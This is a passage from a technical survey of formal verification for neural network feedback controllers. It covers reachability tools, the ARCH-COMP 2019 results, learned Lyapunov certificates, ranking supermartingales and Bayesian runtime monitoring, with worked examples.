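Several other tools developed independently of this line of work. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, represents reachable sets as star sets, each with a centre, a list of directions, and linear limits on how far the set extends along them. For nonlinear plants, NNV relies on CORA, a general reachability tool. CORA can also analyse network controllers itself, using polynomial zonotopes, which are sets with curved boundaries. JuliaReach combines ordinary zonotopes, which have flat faces, with Taylor models for the plant.

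Wang and colleagues compared these tools with POLAR-Express in a paper that also serves as a survey of the field. Their test of output ranges is more demanding than the 2019 Boulder paper's because it combines Flow* with α,β-CROWN, the strongest verifier for networks in isolation. Even with very good intervals, this combination proved no property across 30 problems, although it showed that two were false.

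CORA is also a range method, in the sense that its sets don't record which starting state leads to which later state. It still gave a verdict on 25 of the 29 problems in the main comparison. Three of those verdicts were on a benchmark where Wang and colleagues found that CORA's sets deviated from those of the other tools. CORA's curved sets preserve some of the relations between state variables that a box discards, so the failure of output intervals in 2019 is a good argument against boxes but a weaker one against range methods in general.

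*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) also analyzes the system backwards. It starts from the unsafe states and overapproximates the set of earlier states that could lead to them. If this set contains no starting state, the system is safe. To find states that are certain to reach a goal, it uses an underapproximation, which contains only states that do. FABRIC combines these sets with a forward analysis, and the combination performed better than earlier methods on the paper's benchmarks.

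FABRIC uses little of the Boulder method. Akinwande and colleagues name Flow* as a prominent tool for forward analysis, but they enclose the plant and the network in polyhedra and use a mixed-integer linear program, rather than fitting polynomials. They credit the term "neural feedback system" to the paper that introduced the polyhedra they use, although the term also appears in the title of the 2019 Boulder paper.

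### The ARCH competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems (hybrid systems mix continuous motion with sudden switches). In 2019 it added a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019) describes the first round, whose entrants were NNV, Sherlock and Verisig. Dutta co-wrote the report with developers of NNV and Verisig.

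Three of the five benchmarks came from the 2019 Boulder paper, and the organisers named them after Sherlock. Sherlock-Benchmark-7 is a system with three state variables, Sherlock-Benchmark-9 is TORA, and Sherlock-Benchmark-10 is the simple car. The other two benchmarks were an adaptive cruise control and a cart balancing a pole.

Sherlock verified four of the five problems. It took 41 seconds on benchmark 7, 19.2 on TORA and 329.3 on the car. It computed reachable sets for the cruise control in less than 4 seconds. NNV produced reachable sets for TORA and the cruise control. It ran out of memory on benchmark 7, and the competition version did not support the car's two commands. Verisig had no results on the three Boulder problems, whose controllers were ReLU networks. With retrained tanh networks, it handled part of the cruise control's starting set and the first half-second of the cart-pole.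 The cart-pole controller always pushes with full force to the left or right, and Verisig had to follow a rapidly growing number of possible paths.

This is a good result for Sherlock, but most of the problems came from its own developers. Each team also ran its tool on its own computer, and the organisers did not rank the entrants. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks chosen may have favoured some tools. For the group's influence, it mattered more that its examples became part of a shared test set. POLAR's developers entered the same category in 2022. It is unconfirmed whether the 2025 and 2026 editions still include the three Boulder problems, or which tools can now solve them.

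All three entrants in 2019 proved properties only up to a fixed time, which was 20 time units for TORA. A flowpipe covers a finite time, so a system proved safe for that time could still fail later. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggested using certificates to get proofs without a time limit.

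## Certificates and monitoring: the work of Ravanbakhsh, Chakarov and Chou

A certificate can prove something about a system for all future time, without anyone computing where the system goes. The steered car is a simple case. While *s* = *y* + *θ* is between −1 and 1, the network's command is *u* = −*s*. Now take the function

*V* = *y*² + *yθ* + *θ*².

*V* equals 0 when the car is centred and pointing straight ahead, and is positive in every other state. Along the car's motion, d*V*/d*t* = −*V*, so *V* keeps falling. Every state with *V* ≤ ¾ has both *s* and *y* between −1 and 1. A car that starts in this region therefore never leaves it, stays within 1 unit of the lane's centre, and settles towards the centre. This proof doesn't cover the corner *y* = 1, *θ* = 1, where *V* = 3 and the steering is at its limit.

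Control engineers call *V* a Lyapunov function. The theory is more than a century old, but Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) point out in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that nobody has had a general method for finding such functions that also works on large systems. Ravanbakhsh, Chakarov and Chou did not mainly study neural networks, so most of their influence on neural network verification would have to come through other people.

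### Learning from counterexamples and demonstrations

A Lyapunov function applies to a system whose controller is already fixed. A control Lyapunov function *V* requires only that, in every state except the target, at least one permitted command makes *V* fall. For many systems, a known formula then turns *V* into a controller.

Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2018), in *Learning Control Lyapunov Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, search for *V* among weighted sums of fixed terms. For the car, these could be *ay*² + *byθ* + *cθ*², with unknown weights *a*, *b* and *c*. Their method repeats three steps:

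1. A learner proposes weights that satisfy all the constraints collected so far.
2. A verifier looks for a counterexample, a state where *V* is not positive or where no permitted command makes it fall. If there is none, the search has succeeded.
3. A demonstrator supplies a command for the counterexample. The learner discards all weights for which *V* is not positive there or does not fall under that command.

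Suppose the learner first proposes *y*² + *θ*². Its rate of change is 2*θ*(*y* + *u*), which is 0 whenever *θ* = 0, whatever the command. The verifier might return the state *y* = 1, *θ* = 0, where the car is left of centre and pointing straight ahead. The demonstrator's command there is hard right, *u* = −1, so *V* changes at the rate −*b*, and *b* must be positive. This one counterexample rules out at least half of the possible weights, including the first proposal.

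Without the demonstrator, each constraint would require only that some command work at the counterexample. Finding weights that satisfy many such either-or constraints is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The demonstrator supplies a specific command, which turns each constraint into a linear inequality that is much easier to handle. Bad commands can make the search fail, but they can't produce a false certificate, because the verifier checks every proposal against the equations of motion.

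The linear inequalities leave a flat-sided region of possible weights, and the learner proposes the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside it. Each counterexample removes at least everything on one side of a plane through that centre, so the largest ellipsoid in what remains has at most 8/9 of the previous one's volume. The search stops when the ellipsoid's volume drops below that of a ball of a chosen tiny radius, which takes at most about 98 rounds per weight with the paper's settings. If it stops without a certificate, no function of the chosen form fits the demonstrator with a margin, though a function of another form might still work.

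One experiment used TORA, the cart with a swinging arm from the previous section. The demonstrator was a model-predictive controller, which plans 30 steps ahead by numerical optimisation and has no guarantee of its own. With ten weights to find, the search could in theory have taken nearly 1,000 rounds. It took 76 rounds, 19 demonstrations and eight minutes on a laptop. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan also tried random samples in place of counterexamples. That search succeeded in six of ten runs, and its best run took 535 demonstrations and 43 minutes. Their earlier method, which had no demonstrator, found nothing within two hours on any of the eight benchmarks, including TORA. The largest benchmark had eight state variables, and the new method solved it in 46 minutes. The proofs apply to models in which polynomials replace functions such as the sine.

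The idea of alternating between a proposer and a checker predates the 2018 paper. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan call it identical to counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed for generating programs. In 2014, James Kapinski, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used simulations and counterexamples to find Lyapunov functions for systems with fixed controllers. The 2018 paper's main additions were the demonstrator and the limit on the number of rounds.

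### Neural networks as Lyapunov functions

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) used a similar loop but made *V* a neural network. Its learner adjusts the network and the controller together by gradient descent, reducing a penalty for violations of the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states. The solver dReal then searches for violations everywhere outside a tiny ball around the target, and any it finds are added to the samples. dReal sometimes reports a false violation but never misses a real one, so a search that finds none proves that the conditions hold throughout the region searched.

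Chang and colleagues used the networks to prove stability over larger regions than standard methods did, on problems such as landing a drone and balancing a jointed robot. But they gave up the limit on the number of rounds, because gradient descent on a network's weights doesn't guarantee one. Their controllers were almost always linear, so the network mostly served as the certificate rather than as part of the system being verified.

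Chang and colleagues cite two earlier loops of this kind, both using polynomials, as related work rather than as the source of their method. One is very probably Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's, judging by its place in an alphabetical reference list. Chang and colleagues object that such methods cannot learn a controller and a Lyapunov function together. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan had avoided that problem by taking commands from the demonstrator and deriving the controller afterwards.

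The survey by Dawson and colleagues cites neither Ravanbakhsh nor Chakarov among its 101 references. It describes the 2014 method of Kapinski, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues as a forerunner, but says that early methods of this type were not widely adopted because they scaled poorly. It credits Chang and colleagues with the first method to learn a controller and a Lyapunov function jointly. Sicun Gao co-wrote both the survey and the paper by Chang and colleagues.

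*Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020) matches Ravanbakhsh's loop more closely. Its learner solves a convex problem, its verifier finds counterexamples by mixed-integer programming, and an argument about cutting away possible functions guarantees that the loop ends. The method needs no demonstrator because the network already supplies the commands. If it draws on Ravanbakhsh's method, which is unconfirmed, it would be the most direct link between his work and the verification of neural controllers.

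The loop is still in use. *PolarNet* (2026) describes it as the design of several neural Lyapunov methods, though other methods have moved away from it. PolarNet changes the network's structure so that *V* has only one critical point, and some other networks are positive by construction, which leaves less to learn. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) adds a neural network to a quadratic function and checks the sum with a solver of the same general type as dReal.

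The main obstacle is checking that a certificate's conditions hold throughout a region. One simple approach tests them on a grid and uses a limit on how fast they can change to cover the gaps. For a system with one state variable, if a condition can change by at most 4 per unit of distance and the grid points are 0.01 apart, a margin of 0.02 at every point is enough. But a grid with the same spacing that covers −1 to 1 in each of four variables has about 1.6 billion points. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) still calls verification the main challenge, because simple interval bounds are often too loose to be useful and logic-based solvers scale badly. It proposes a branch-and-bound method that gets tighter bounds from limits on the network's second and third derivatives. Some researchers now use α,β-CROWN for this kind of check.

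### Supermartingales: proofs about chance

Chakarov's certificates apply to systems with randomness. For example, a counter might start at 10 and at each step go down by 1 with probability ¾ or up by 1 with probability ¼. It could go up every time, so a worst-case analysis can't prove that it will reach 0. But on average it drops by ½ per step.

Let *X* be the counter's value after *n* steps, and stop counting steps when the counter reaches 0. Until then, *X* + *n*/2 is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its present value. It starts at 10, so its expected value remains 10. Since *X* is never negative, the expected value of *n*/2 can't exceed 10, so the counter takes at most 20 steps on average to reach 0.

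In *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013) gave a rule for proving that programs stop. The rule requires an expression that is at least 0 while the program runs, never falls below some fixed limit, and drops on average by at least a fixed amount ε at each step. They call this expression a ranking supermartingale, and if one exists, the program stops with probability 1.

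To prove this, they add ε to the expression for every step taken. The sum is still a supermartingale with a lower limit, so by a standard theorem it settles at a finite value with probability 1. If the program ran forever, the total added would grow without limit, and the sum could stay finite only if the expression fell without limit, which is impossible because the expression has a fixed lower limit.

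The rule doesn't work for every program that stops. A counter that goes up or down with equal probability also reaches 0 with probability 1, but its average change is 0, so no ranking supermartingale exists.

Their tool finds these expressions by starting from a linear expression with unknown coefficients and converting the conditions on all states into a finite set of linear inequalities. In one example, a tortoise starts 30 units ahead of a hare and moves 1 unit per round. The hare moves in half of the rounds, by a random distance between 0 and 10. The tortoise's lead shrinks by 1.5 units per round on average, so the hare overtakes the tortoise with probability 1.

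Martingales can also be used to bound how far a quantity is likely to stray. In another example, a robot estimates its position over 500 moves, each of which adds an error of up to 0.05. The total error could reach 25 in the worst case, but the inequality in the paper implies that the probability of an error of 3 or more is at most about 5.5%. The paper gives 0.15%, apparently because of an arithmetic slip.

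Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan had already developed similar rules for programs with a finite set of random choices. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan extended these rules to continuous random quantities and automated part of the search. F. G. Foster had published a related theorem about random processes in 1953.

### From random programs to neural controllers

By 2015, theorists outside Boulder had explicitly built on the ranking-supermartingale rule, extending it to programs whose choices have no fixed probabilities. This is clear evidence that the method influenced program analysis.

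Supermartingales can also certify a neural controller in a system with random disturbances. Suppose a function *V* is never negative, is at most 1 in every starting state, and is at least 10 in every unsafe state. Suppose *V* also drops on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the system reaches its target or an unsafe state. The system must then eventually reach one or the other, and the expected value of *V* at that point is at most 1. The probability of ending in an unsafe state is therefore at most 10%, so the controller reaches the target safely with a probability of at least 90%.

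Krishnendu Chatterjee, Thomas Henzinger, Mathias Lechner and Đorđe Žikelić developed a learner-verifier method that trains neural networks as both the controller and the certificate. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) cites that method, and *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites the group's work on controllers with guarantees of this type. *VeRecycle* (2025) examines what happens to such guarantees when the system changes after certification.

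The link back to Chakarov is plausible but only partly documented. *Termination Analysis of Probabilistic Programs with Martingales*, a survey chapter by Chatterjee, Fu and Novotný, cites the 2013 Boulder paper, so at least one of the four, Chatterjee, knew of it. But the chapter lists it among five references to research on programming languages, as background rather than as a source of its methods. It is unconfirmed whether the papers on neural supermartingales cite it.

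In 2016, Chakarov, Yuen-Lam Voronin and Sankaranarayanan published the dissertation's rules for proving that a system stays in a set of states or returns to it. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025) may also build on this work, since it addresses a broader class of requirements on endless runs that includes both properties, but a direct influence is again unconfirmed.

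### Chou's estimation and monitoring

Chou's work deals with quantities that engineers don't know until a system is running. In 2019 Chou and Sankaranarayanan published a method for estimating the unknown parameters of differential equations from noisy measurements. It uses Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to parameter values that make the measurements more likely. It divides the possible values into cells and uses reachable sets to bound the likelihood of the measurements over each cell.

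For example, suppose two cells are equally probable, and the likelihood lies between 0.2 and 0.3 in the first and between 0.6 and 0.8 in the second. The probability that the true value is in the second cell is then at least 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or 67%, and at most 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. Smaller cells give tighter bounds but take more computation.

In 2020 Chou, Hansol Yoon and Sankaranarayanan applied a related idea to collision warnings. An observer can measure a vehicle's position and speed but not its steering or throttle commands, so their monitor estimates those commands using Bayes' rule. It then combines the estimate with precomputed reachable sets to calculate the probability of a collision in the next few seconds. They tested it on flight data from an uncrewed aircraft. Both papers use hand-written equations of motion, and there is no confirmed application of either method to a neural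 network.

Other researchers have since combined monitoring with certificates. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) is about checking certificates while a system runs, and it cites earlier work that does the same for neural certificates. Any connection with Chou's work is unconfirmed.
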